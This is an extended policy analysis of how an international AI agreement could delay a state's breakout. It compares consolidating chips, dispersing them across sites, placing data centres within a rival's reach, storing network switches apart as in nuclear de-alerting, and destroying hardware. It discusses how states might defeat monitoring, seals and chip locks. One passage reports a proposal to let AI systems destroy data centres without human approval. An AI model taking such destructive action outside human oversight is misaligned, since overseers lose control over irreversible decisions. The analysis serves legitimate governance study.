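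Smuggling gives some idea of how far sales records can be trusted. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from an American think tank, cites six news outlets that independently reported large-scale smuggling of AI chips to China. The reports add up to tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024 alone, and one smuggler reportedly handled an order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Sales records for these chips name the wrong buyer. The comparison is slightly unfair to the 98.5 per cent estimate, because the smugglers had to deceive only American exporters. Under an agreement, China's own authorities would also be looking for the chips, which would still need power and cooling. But the smuggling does suggest that tracing customers would work much less well if the government concerned wanted to keep some chips back.

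### How concentration might deter a breakout

Once the chips are in known buildings, removing them is easy to notice. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start immediately with simple methods, counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to make sure none leave. At 72 per rack, a stock of 100,000 accelerators fills about 1,400 racks, which a state could not take out through a monitored door unnoticed. Under Article V, any unannounced move would itself be a violation.

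A host that wants to use the chips where they stand has to expel the inspectors or disable the cameras, and other states would know within hours. They would already know from the host's register where the cluster was, how many chips it had and how the chips were connected. The draft allows them, as a last resort, to sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Scher and colleagues expect this threat to deter a state from trying. They saw no need to require data centres to be far from cities, since they think the sites could probably be shut down without much collateral damage.

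Historical examples of disabling facilities by force include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which could contribute the most to a frontier cluster, both have them, so a threat to bomb a data centre in either country would be far less believable. A small number of sites is also easier for the host to defend. Concentrating chips makes them technically simpler to disable, but whether anyone would dare to do it depends on who is breaking out.

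### A cluster ready for use

The same concentration would help a host government that expelled the inspectors. In a large data centre, it would have tens of thousands of chips already in racks, with power, cooling and trained staff, so it would not need to move or build anything. If Article V had brought in chips from universities and small companies, the government would not even need to track those down, and the stock would be somewhat larger than before the agreement.

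The following cases illustrate this using the earlier formula for other states' response time (reassembly plus training, minus the time before they notice). They assume an eight-week training run and the same invented durations as before: one week to release the chips, four to restore a missing backend network and two to test it.

| Starting position | Reassembly time (weeks) | Time before others notice (weeks) | Time to respond (weeks) |
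|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data centre without monitoring | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Monitored data centre, networks intact | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Monitored data centre, backend removed | 7 | 0 | 15 |
| Scattered chips collected at a new site | 14 | 10 | 12 |

Monitoring a large data centre that stays where it is clearly helps, since the same building would otherwise go unwatched. Almost all of the gain comes from earlier notice, because reassembly takes only one week instead of none. Moving small clusters into a large facility, however, replaces a slow and possibly hidden reassembly with a fast and visible one. In the example, this leaves other states with less time unless something inside the facility also slows the host down. If they had noticed early that the scattered chips were being collected, they would have had the 21 weeks calculated before, more than in any of the monitored cases.

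This objection applies particularly to whitesites. The draft by Scher and colleagues would keep frontier training banned until it could be done safely, possibly for decades. Under Plan A, companies would instead resume large training runs in the early 2030s, inside monitored data centres and below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. The sites licensed for those runs would need working training networks, so a host that expelled the auditors would have a frontier cluster the same day.

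Under the draft agreement, a state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, send its covered clusters abroad or make them permanently inoperable under supervision. Scher and colleagues say this goes further than anything they could readily find in earlier treaties, and they cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. A government determined to break out would probably ignore this requirement along with the rest of the agreement.

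### Seals, switches and slower links

Defenders of consolidation have three replies, each involving a measure applied to the chips after they are gathered. The simplest is to turn them off. The draft requires hardware to be shut down whenever inspectors cannot be confident about its use, and inspectors would then continuously verify that it stays off. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already works on this scale, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. But a seal only reveals that someone has broken it. A state in a breakout would not mind being detected, and it might take days or weeks to restart and test the machines. Keeping chips off would also be expensive in normal times. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, argues that unplugging chips wastes much of their value and that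 AI companies would lobby hard against losing their main source of revenue.

A stronger reply is to let other states turn the chips off from a distance. The draft would allow the agreement's Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, to disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. Scher and colleagues also mention two more drastic options that they leave out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install killswitches in each other's clusters, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. The licence is the better design for a breakout because it takes effect without a signal, whereas a host could block a killswitch by cutting the outside cables before it expelled anyone. If the licence had to be renewed every week, a state that quit would get at most a week of computation before the chips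 stopped, unless it could defeat the licence check.

It is uncertain how soon such locks could be ready and how well they would hold. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate by Onni Aarne and others of two to five years for a good version, with weaker ones available in months. That estimate assumes an owner who tampers in secret and has much to lose if caught. A state in open breakout has no such reason for restraint, so it may defeat a lock that holds against secret tampering. Plan A would similarly let either country halt the chips at any time. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* concedes that the technology might not be ready in time and that cruder kill switches would have to serve until it is. Each government would also have to accept that a rival could shut down its AI services during any dispute.

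The third reply is to limit what the chips can do while they run. The draft lets the technical body restrict the chips' speed, their memory access, their numerical precision or the bandwidth between them. Removing the backend network, which cuts that bandwidth, has the clearest effect on reassembly and accounts for the difference between the second and third rows of the table. This measure depends on consolidation, because inspectors could not otherwise check that thousands of networks were still missing. Consolidation in turn needs a physical limit of this kind, because on its own it gives a warning but little delay.

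Marsh proposes public funding for a standard kit that would convert a data centre to run only approved models, followed by trials at small American sites. Fitting it widely would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, whom a government would have to train in advance. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, similarly recommends building a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally, which would remain useful after a host had expelled inspectors.

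### What consolidation would cost

Small owners would bear the most direct burden. A university department with three eight-chip servers would still own them but would have to send them to a monitored facility and use them over a network. Scher and colleagues do not consider this onerous, since cloud customers already work this way, and they are probably right about many users. Their argument is less convincing for a hospital that keeps its servers on site so that patient records never leave the building, or for a laboratory whose instruments need an immediate response.

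Governments would have to pay or force some owners to take part. The draft suggests buying chips outright or subsidising electricity for owners who move them voluntarily. At the draft's 2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, buying 1,000 would cost about $31 million. The US government could also seize chips for public use, but the Fifth Amendment would require it to compensate their owners.

For larger companies the main burden would be administrative. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers also have to register and accept inspections. It guesses that chip prices would rise by a few per cent, and suggests that the increase would soon be hard to notice because the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year.

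The loss of secrecy is harder to quantify. Inspectors would work near commercial models, users' data and, in some places, military systems. Intelligence agencies and armed forces may own more than 16 H100-equivalents for work unrelated to AI, and the draft would allow less intrusive checks at such sites. Other parties might see the lighter checks as unfair, or the sites as obvious places to hide a training run. A register precise enough to help other states disable a cluster in a breakout would also be just as useful for planning an attack on a state that had complied.

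Finally, the monitored facilities need room for the chips. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but that gathering the smaller clusters might take longer because the receiving facilities might have to expand. The 120-day deadline leaves almost no slack for this, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about as long, at four months by Finke's figure. Chips that arrived before the new halls were ready would have to be stored switched off, and their owners could not use them in the meantime.

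## The case for spreading chips across separate sites or placing them within a rival's reach

Consolidation gives other states early warning of a breakout, but it leaves the host with most of a training cluster already built. To address this, the parties could instead spread the chips across many supervised sites, each too small for a frontier run, or they could allow large data centres but put them where a rival can easily destroy them. The AI Futures Project proposes the second option as part of Plan A. The first has no prominent advocate in print, so the case for it here is reconstructed from the arithmetic of training.

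### One stock at one, ten and a hundred sites

Suppose a state wants to complete a prohibited run of 10²⁷ FLOP with its 200,000 H100-equivalents, which need 300 megawatts in total, as Colossus did. If each chip again reaches half its peak 8-bit speed and each rack holds 72 chips, the three arrangements compare as follows.

| Sites | Chips per site | Power per site | Time for one site to finish the run alone | Racks to move to bring all the chips together |
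|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 300 megawatts | 58 days | 0 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 30 megawatts | 1.6 years | 2,500 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 3 megawatts | 16 years | 2,750 |

With ten sites, the state cannot finish quickly at any one of them. It has to bring the chips together or connect the sites by cable. Bringing them together would take about 250 lorry loads from nine guarded buildings, at ten racks per lorry. Powering and cooling the chips at the destination is a bigger obstacle, because a site built for 30 megawatts would need another 270 and matching cooling. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), securing power and a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, which is one of the fastest countries for this. Dispersing the chips therefore also disperses the power supply, which is harder to move.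 A state could prepare by building an empty hall with its own substation, but it would have to explain the hall's purpose.

Operators of ordinary AI services also have their own reasons to spread inference across sites, since users get faster answers from a data centre near them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, forecast in 2025 that frontier training would need single data centres of five gigawatts by 2028, while inference would need a broad network of sites around the country.

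The argument works only for a cap near today's frontier. A site with 2,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the MIRI draft, in under six days. For that to take a year, each site could have no more than about 32 chips, and the same stock would have to be spread across 6,250 sites.

### Joining the sites by fibre

The state's other option is to leave the chips where they are and train across all the sites at once. Each site first averages the gradients of its own copies of the model, and only the result has to travel. The long-distance traffic therefore depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of chips. In a common scheme, in which N sites pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, each site sends

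2 × (N − 1) / N × G

at every step, where G is the size of the gradient. For DeepSeek-R1, with a gradient of 1.34 terabytes, this comes to 1.34 terabytes for two sites and 2.4 for ten. It can never exceed 2.7, however many sites take part.

One pair of modern optical fibres can carry roughly 20 terabits (2.5 terabytes) a second in each direction. Ten sites could therefore complete the exchange in about one second, which would lengthen a ten-second training step by a tenth. Distance adds little to this time, since light covers 1,000 kilometres of fibre in five milliseconds.

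Companies already train single models across several data centres. Google has said that it trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, this way. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated fibre network between AI data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia, so that they could work on the same training run. Both companies planned these connections in advance and had the equipment for them, so the examples show that multi-site training works but not that a state could improvise it in a few weeks. They still defeat the simple case for dispersal, because ten small data centres joined by fast lines are almost as good as one large one.

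Dispersal therefore also needs a cap on bandwidth between sites. Under Lucid Computing's cap of 125 megabytes a second per rack, a site with 20,000 chips, or about 278 racks, could exchange data with other sites at 35 gigabytes a second. The ten-site exchange would then take 69 seconds instead of one, so a training step with ten seconds of computation would take 79 seconds in total. The run would last about 15 months, only slightly less than the 19 months one site would need alone. Low-communication training could shorten the run considerably, because it reduces the traffic between sites.

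A state in open breakout would remove the cap, so the delay depends on what is physically there once it has done so. The invented example allowed one week to release the chips, four to restore the backend and two to test it. If L is the number of weeks needed to equip the lines between sites, and crews can work on the lines and the backend at the same time, then

R = 1 + max(4, L) + 2.

If the lines take ten weeks, reassembly takes 13 weeks, compared with seven in a single monitored data centre without a backend. If spare fibre already runs to every site and the lines take only two weeks, dispersal adds no delay. Spare fibre is a likely preparation, because telecommunications companies routinely bury more strands than they need and inspectors inside a data centre cannot easily tell what lies under the road outside. They could more easily check for the transmission equipment that the fibre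 needs at each end.

### The burden on inspectors

Scher and colleagues' draft favours fewer sites, largely because of the labour involved. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats physical security as a prerequisite, since someone has to control access, guard the building and check that monitoring devices are wired correctly. Much of this work is the same for a small site as for a large one. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people on 35-hour weeks. If every site needs four posts, one site takes 20 people, ten take 200 and a hundred take 2,000.

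Equipment costs grow more slowly because they depend on the amount of traffic. Network taps, for example, copy the data on a line without interrupting it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that optical taps for a data centre's internal traffic would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the centre's total cost. Splitting one building into ten should leave that share roughly unchanged.

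Spreading chips equally across a hundred sites helps inspectors in one way, because a lapse at one site exposes only one per cent of the stock rather than possibly all of it. This helps mainly against secret training, because a state that breaks out openly can expel the inspectors from every site on the same day.

### Data centres within a rival's reach

Under Plan A, the parties would slow the development of more capable AI but keep building data centres, so a later breakout would have far more computing power behind it. Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, puts the growth at about a hundredfold by the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040 in its critique *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the executive director of the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if the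 deal broke down, the parties are meant to destroy the computing capacity built since it began and return to roughly what they had before.

The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Each new data centre would have a kill switch that either the United States or China could use. American chips would also need encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. A chip that stopped receiving its messages would stop working.

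Because a state might secretly disable such devices, the plan also places each side's new data centres within the other's reach. The United States would build its data centres in a country such as Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build its own in Canada. Kokotajlo described this to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, as a "very dumb, non-technical mechanism". If a conflict broke out, perhaps over Taiwan, each side could easily seize the other's data centres. Kokotajlo expects that the owners would destroy their own chips first to prevent their capture.

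Placing data centres within a rival's reach addresses a weakness of consolidation, since neither rival is likely to dare to bomb a data centre on the other's soil. Striking an American data centre in Mongolia would still be an attack on American property, and possibly on American staff, but it would be a smaller step towards war. Kokotajlo argues that frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and that this arrangement gives them a less dangerous way to get the same result.

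Data centres are easy to damage. According to Brookings, Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, damaging the structures and cutting the power, and the fire-suppression systems caused further water damage. Disabling transformers or cooling can take a large cluster offline, but it may leave the chips intact, and a state might salvage them and install them elsewhere. For a lasting effect, an attacker would have to destroy the racks or hold the site.

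### Cold storage

Some chips would stay out of the rival's reach. Forethought says that each country would keep a reserve in "cold storage" equal to its computing capacity before the deal. The reserve would make the agreement easier to accept, since no country would end up with less than it started with. But it also limits how much destroying the new data centres would delay a state that quit, because that state would still have a stock that was large enough for frontier training when the deal began.

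Destruction therefore removes the extra speed that the deal would have given a breakout, but does not prevent one. It also would not fully restore the situation before the deal. Forethought points out that companies would have to publish their new algorithms during the deal, including those the parties judged too dangerous to use. The chips in cold storage could run those algorithms, so the same hardware could do more than it could before the agreement.

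The reserve also favours the United States over China. In Plan A's scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing capacity, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent. Their shares of the capacity in cold storage are 80, 8 and 12 per cent. If mutual destruction left only the reserve, China's capacity would fall from roughly half that of the United States to a tenth.

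### Detecting, destroying and choosing

Forethought raises three objections to the scheme, and the first is that detection may come too late. The fear behind Plan A is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. More computing power would shorten it. Forethought attributes to the AI Futures Project an estimate that ten times the computing capacity makes the process five times as fast, while Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his team would guess about three times. An explosion that would have lasted a year at the start of the deal would therefore take about two and a half months by the first estimate and about four months by the second.

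| Growth in computing capacity | Duration at five times per tenfold growth | Duration at three times per tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1 year |
| 100-fold (2033) | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 10,000-fold (2040) | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

By 2040, a detection system that took a few days would be too slow on the first estimate and barely fast enough on the second. Forethought imagines a state that compromises the monitoring equipment, then breaks out in secret while continually copying its model weights and discoveries to a safe place. That state would still have a head start after the other side destroyed its data centres. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, likewise argues that deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI projects requires observing those projects, which is harder than advocates of the approach acknowledge. A state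 with this much to gain from a few days' secrecy would probably not announce its exit, so the other side would have to detect it.

The second objection is that the rival might not be able to destroy the data centres quickly enough. The violator might disable the shutdown devices in advance, disrupt its rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend the data centres. As a partial remedy, Forethought suggests banning each country's military from the area around its own data centres. A third power would make the arrangement harder. If Europe caught up with the leaders, some of its data centres might be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then depend on China to destroy part of Europe's capacity, and could do little if China and Europe broke the agreement together.

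Forethought is most concerned about the third objection, that a government able to destroy the violator's data centres might choose not to. Nuclear deterrence restrains a country from attacking because its enemy would strike back, and here the same restraint would protect the violator. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race. Destroying them would immediately harm China's economy and leave it with a tenth of America's computing capacity instead of about half. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, since otherwise the United States could soon rebuild, and by then these might make up most of the physical economy.

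The "continue" messages make this choice somewhat easier, because China would only have to stop sending them and could start again if the crisis passed, whereas it could not undo an attack. But the threat is also weaker, because the violator would still have the stopped chips, and its engineers could work on unlocking them for as long as they held the site.

The closest thing to a reply comes from Kokotajlo's interview with Lawfare, in which he called mutual destruction a fail-safe that makes Plan A less risky but is not strictly necessary to it. He agreed that using it would crash the economy, and said governments would therefore do so only if they truly feared that the other side would reach superintelligence and attack. This reasonably explains why a government might eventually act, but it does not answer Forethought's worry that leaders change, that their fear of AI may fade over a decade,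 and that a few days of hesitation could be fatal.

Forethought doubts that either country would bomb the data centres, because both would lose theirs. It therefore suggests letting highly reliable AI systems do so without human approval once they detect a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy both countries' data centres before anyone had checked it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sees a benefit in the mutual losses. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as preferring a button that stops everyone's computing to one that lets a few powers switch off only their opponents.

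### The host countries

The scheme also needs the consent of countries that have no obvious wish to become targets. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as strategically convenient, although host governments have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty and security guarantees. One critic Zvi quotes cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China had chosen Canada as an easy target for the United States. Zvi does not think this is an especially hard part of the problem if the economics work.

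The host would gain influence over both parties. Brookings warns that a country hosting many American data centres could use them as leverage in a dispute, and that relocating them would be expensive. The host could also use its own laws to demand data or changes to operations. It might seize the chips, which the scheme is meant to prevent the owner from doing.

Building abroad could also be slow. Anthropic estimated that the United States would need at least 50 gigawatts for AI by 2028, an enormous amount for a country of about 3.5 million people to supply. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If that cost scales with capacity, delaying 50 gigawatts by a year would cost about $250 billion. Distance is a smaller problem. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel 10,000 kilometres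 of cable and back. Few people chatting with a model would notice that delay, though it might matter for voice calls or for controlling machines.

### Dispersal and consolidation compared

Unlike siting for vulnerability, dispersal and consolidation do not depend on anyone being willing to destroy a data centre. The two can be compared directly by assuming that the parties inspect every site and remove the backend networks in both cases, and by using the same invented durations as before.

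| Yardstick | One large site | Ten smaller sites |
|---|---|---|
| Delay added | 7 weeks of reassembly | 7 weeks if fast lines are ready, 13 if they take ten weeks to equip |
| Visibility | Inspectors see any work in the building | Inspectors see work at the sites but may miss fibre laid between them |
| Difficulty of reversal | Needs switches, cables and crews | Also needs long-distance transmission equipment, or power for all the chips at one site |
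| Burden in normal times | Fewer guards, but owners of small clusters must move them | About ten times as many guards, but more chips can stay near their users |

Dispersing the chips causes a longer delay and is harder to reverse than consolidating them, but only when inspectors can rule out fast data links between the sites. Otherwise, consolidation is safer, because its delay does not depend on anything outside the building. If a training run takes eight weeks and other states learn of the breakout immediately, they have 15 weeks to respond with a single site and 15 to 21 weeks with ten.

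Rivals would find ten sites harder to disable than one, though, so they would spend some of the extra time planning a larger operation. But a training run spread over ten sites depends on the cables between them. Cutting a cable could interrupt it without an attack on any data centre, at least until the operator restarted with the remaining sites or repaired the line.

The number of sites matters as much as the decision to spread the chips. Splitting one site into ten raises the time a single site needs for the training run from 58 days to 1.6 years. Going from ten sites to a hundred would again multiply the number of guards by ten, but the state would have to move only 250 more racks than the 2,500 it would with ten sites.

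## The case for storing key components apart, as with nuclear warheads and missiles

Spreading chips across many sites multiplies the number of guards needed and leaves inspectors worrying about buried fibre links between the sites. An agreement could instead leave the chips together and remove a component they need for training. Since the end of the Cold War, analysts have proposed a similar approach for nuclear weapons, called de-alerting, in which warheads are kept apart from missiles, or a part needed for launch is removed, so that nobody can fire a missile quickly. *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas, 2001) defines de-alerting as lengthening the time it takes to launch nuclear weapons after a decision to do so. The equivalent quantity for a training cluster is reassembly time.

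### Slowing a launch

*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) argues from an incident in January 1995, when Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked as if it might be an American missile. Officers took about eight minutes to conclude that it was heading out to sea, which left only a few minutes before the deadline for responding to an attack. If missiles took a day or a week to prepare, leaders would have to wait and find out whether such an alarm was real.

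The lightest measure is to pin open the switch that lets a missile's engines ignite, as the United States did with its Minuteman II missiles in 1991. To reverse this, crews must enter each silo and remove the pin by hand. In a later chapter, *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, Blair estimates that a similar switch in the silos and a comparable step on submarines would add about 24 hours to the time needed to ready most of the American force. Technicians could also disable a launch-critical part, such as the guidance system. Karas thinks this would delay a launch by hours or at most days, and notes that the other side might not know whether the missile had a backup.

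Removing the warheads takes the longest to reverse. Karas estimates that reinstalling them would take hours to days for a single missile but weeks to months for tens or hundreds, because crews can reinstall only a few warheads at a time. He quotes an earlier study by Blair, which found that the US Air Force would need years to rearm all its land-based missiles because it had too few vehicles, tools and trained crews.

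| Measure | Estimated time to reverse | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the ignition switches open | About 24 hours for most of the force | Inspections, which give modest confidence |
| Disable a launch-critical part | Hours, or at most days | Sampling inspections and sensors on silo doors |
| Move warheads into neighbouring silos | Days to weeks | Monitoring of both warheads and missiles |
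| Move warheads to central depots | Weeks to months | An exact count of stored warheads, and inspections of missiles |

Blair and colleagues also suggested electronic seals that would report by encrypted satellite link if anyone put a removed part back. David Mosher and Lowell Schwartz of RAND studied ten ways to make a mistaken launch less likely, according to *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's summary of their seminar. Mosher favoured placing heat, noise, motion and video sensors around the silos, with separate land and satellite lines to a monitoring centre in the other country. Trust in such equipment would take time to build. Mosher's *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2004) scheduled sensors for monitoring launch readiness five to seven years into the plan.

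Inspectors can learn more by checking that missiles carry no warheads than by monitoring the warheads in storage. Karas considered tracking every warhead into guarded storage and saw little advantage in it, because the owner might have spares elsewhere and inspectors would still have to check the missiles. Podvig and Serrat (2017), in *Lock them Up*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, based their proposal on verifying that warheads are absent. Russia would keep its shorter-range nuclear weapons, an estimated 2,000 warheads, in twelve national depots, and the United States would move its roughly 180 bombs in Europe to central storage. Inspectors would visit the bases to confirm that no warheads were there, and could use a radiation detector to check any suspicious object. They would not enter the depots or learn how many warheads were inside.

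### The race to re-alert

The main objection to de-alerting is that it might make a crisis more dangerous. Each side would fear that the other was restoring its missiles. If the first to finish could destroy the other's forces, both would have a reason to hurry. Central depots make the problem worse, because a few rearmed missiles could destroy most of a rival's stored warheads. Blair acknowledges this danger and would use depots only with very strict monitoring, agreed rules for re-alerting and the participation of other nuclear states.

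One reply is to give both sides equal reversal times, so that neither gains by starting first. Karas makes this a condition of any stable scheme but shows how hard it is to meet. The largest Russian missiles carried ten warheads, while most American land-based missiles carried three, so reloading the same number of missiles would restore more Russian warheads. The United States, however, could return its bombers to alert within days.

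Another reply is to keep a reserve that would survive an attack. Under the 1997 proposal, almost 600 American warheads would have stayed at sea, where Russia could not find them. Blair's later scheme would spread 500 warheads on each side among silos, submarines and bomber bases, near the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. A state that rearmed first would still face retaliation. Blair also argues that existing forces would race to higher alert in a crisis anyway. The Future of Life Institute proposes giving up the option of launching on warning, which would remove the reason to re-alert land-based missiles.

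In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) doubted that a smaller alert force would help. He calculated that with 500 alert warheads on each side, Russia's forces would be no safer from a first strike, so Russia would still want to be able to launch quickly. This assumes that both countries would keep arranging their forces much as before, whereas Blair's scheme would rearrange them. Podvig also thought that verifiable de-alerting would probably make an accident more likely. He proposed keeping all forces at low readiness without revealing their status, so that a rival would see no change to react to. Arms Control Wonk (2005), a blog on nuclear policy, had objected to an earlier version of this idea, arguing that secrecy breeds suspicion. Without inspections to reassure it, a government might wrongly conclude that its rival was reinstalling missile batteries.

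Experts still disagree about whether the replies are good enough. Karas found no measure that convincingly met all his conditions, though he thought several would work for missiles that the parties already intended to scrap. UNIDIR's *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (2013) concludes that de-alerting can be done securely and stably.

### Choosing the parts

De-alerting mainly protects against mistakes, whereas a breakout is deliberate. A 24-hour delay is nearly sixty times as long as a missile's 25-minute flight, which is long enough to expose a false alarm, but it would barely slow a state about to start an eight-week training run. Only the measures that take weeks or months to reverse have a useful counterpart in AI. The secrecy Podvig proposes would defeat the purpose, since other states need to see a cluster being reassembled.

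The AI Futures Project's plan for mutually assured compute destruction already borrows from nuclear policy. The separate custody scheme described below is a reconstruction that combines removing the backend network with the nuclear proposals.

A part suitable for separate storage would be essential for training, unnecessary for inference, removable without damage, and hard for a state to replace. No part of a cluster meets all these conditions well.

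| Part | Can AI services run without it? | How technicians remove it | How a state could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backend switches | Mostly | Unplug them and lift them out of the rack | Buy them, though few firms design the fastest switch chips |
| Optical transceivers in the backend | Mostly | Pull them out by hand | Buy them, or take them from other networks |
| Backend network cards | Mostly | Open every server, or replace the main board if the cards are soldered on | Buy them from a small number of makers |
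| Transformers and other power equipment | No | Shut down the hall and bring in heavy lifting gear | Order them, which can take a year or more for large transformers |

Power equipment is the hardest to replace, but removing it would shut down the AI services as well, so this would suit only data centres that the parties wanted to keep idle. Transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, are the easiest to remove, but they are small enough to hide and many ordinary networks use them.

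Switches are probably the best compromise. In a standard three-layer network of 64-port switches, 5,120 switches can connect 65,536 accelerators at full speed, or about one switch for every 13 chips. The same network has about 197,000 links, which would need about 393,000 transceivers if they were all optical. Inspectors could keep a register of 5,120 large, serial-numbered switches much more easily than one of 393,000 finger-sized transceivers.

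Karas's worry about hidden backups also applies to a fast frontend network, which is a backup even though it isn't hidden. The operators would therefore have to store its fast parts separately too.

### Who would hold them

The cheapest arrangement is to leave the switches with their operator, in sealed crates under cameras. The seals and cameras would reveal an early attempt at reassembly, but the state could break the seals on the day it quit the agreement.

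A separate national custodian would do little more. Russia already has one for nuclear weapons, a defence ministry directorate that, according to Podvig and Serrat, keeps the warheads until crews mount them on missiles going on duty. Such a body can stop a disobedient commander. Its AI counterpart could stop a company from training in defiance of its government, but it could not stop the government itself.

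If a foreign government holds the components, the state also needs that government's consent to retrieve them. American nuclear bombs in Europe work this way. At bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, American units of about 110 people each keep bombs that the host country's aircraft would carry, and hand them over only on orders from Washington. But a host that had decided to break out could overpower a unit of that size. To cause a long delay, the switches would have to be stored abroad, perhaps in a neutral country and under seals fitted by both rivals. Inspectors would then verify the switches' absence, as in *Lock them Up*, by checking that the data centre's switch racks were empty.

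Owners would have reason to hesitate because the custodian might refuse to return the equipment after the cap had lawfully ended, or might demand something in exchange. A rival with access to the switches could also install spying devices in them. Joint seals and cameras would reduce this risk, but a cautious owner would still want to examine every switch before using it again.

Foreign custody could also discourage a race to resume training. The custodian could promise to return the other parties' switches as soon as one party quit, so that they could resume training too. This resembles the surviving reserve in the nuclear schemes, but it is a weaker deterrent because a second training run does not undo the first. Equalizing reversal times would also be difficult. American companies design many of the fastest switch chips, while Chinese companies are among the largest makers of optical transceivers.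 If both countries stored the same part, one could probably replace it sooner, so they might have to store different parts.

### Where the analogy fails

A state cannot buy a nuclear warhead, but it can buy a switch. Let P be the number of weeks it needs to obtain a full set by the quickest route, which may be retrieving the stored set, using hidden spares or buying new ones. With the invented durations used earlier (one week to release the chips, four to connect them and two to test them), the reassembly time is

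R = max(1, P) + 4 + 2.

If the switches are in a domestic depot one week away, R is seven weeks. If they are abroad and new ones take 20 weeks to arrive, R is 26 weeks. If the state has hidden a full set of spares, R is seven weeks again, so foreign custody adds no delay.

Even a partial set of spares would help. Suppose training takes a little over eight weeks on the full stock of chips, like the 58-day run described earlier. A state that waits for new switches would finish after about 34 weeks. With spares for half the chips, it could start after seven weeks, train for 17 and finish after 24. With spares for 30 per cent of the chips, it would finish at about the same time as if it had waited. Inspectors would therefore have to find stockpiles much smaller than a full network.

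That search would be harder than looking for warheads. A radiation detector can show that an object is not nuclear, but no comparable test can show whether a switch in a warehouse is meant for a bank, a telephone company or a training cluster. Data centres also have a legitimate need for spares, because equipment in constant use fails regularly. The parties could require accelerators to work only with registered switches, which would make unregistered spares useless, but the scheme would then depend on a lock that the state might break.

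Separate storage also complicates maintenance for missiles. Karas quotes a Russian analyst who objected that a missile without its warhead needs an electronic substitute so that crews can keep checking its condition. Accelerators that keep answering requests are checked as they run, but the stored network equipment is not. The state may find faulty switches and damaged connectors only when it reassembles the system, which would lengthen the final tests. If the parties stored the accelerators as well, the owners could neither use nor routinely test them.

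The most basic difference between the two cases is that a warhead can deter attack in peacetime while stored in a depot, as long as its owner could retrieve it in time, whereas an accelerator is useful only while it runs. Running it requires power, cooling, memory and at least some network links. The parts that operators can remove without stopping it are therefore mostly ones that a state can buy.

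Separate storage would also lose its value as equipment aged. Operators replace accelerators every few years, and switches made for one generation may be too slow for the next. The measure best suits clusters that exist when a cap begins. Later data centres could be built without a training network, so a state that quit the agreement would have no stored equipment to reclaim.

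## The case for destroying surplus hardware

A state that quits an agreement can fetch its switches from a depot, buy new ones or look for a flaw in a lock. But if inspectors have watched its chips being shredded, it must have new ones made, and very few companies can make them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors inside them, and two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. China's supply chain is still emerging, though it already produces some notable chips.

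Destruction is also easy to check. Inspectors can confirm in one visit that a chip has been destroyed, and they learn nothing about what it used to compute. They have to monitor a running chip for as long as the cap lasts, often close to secret models and users' data.
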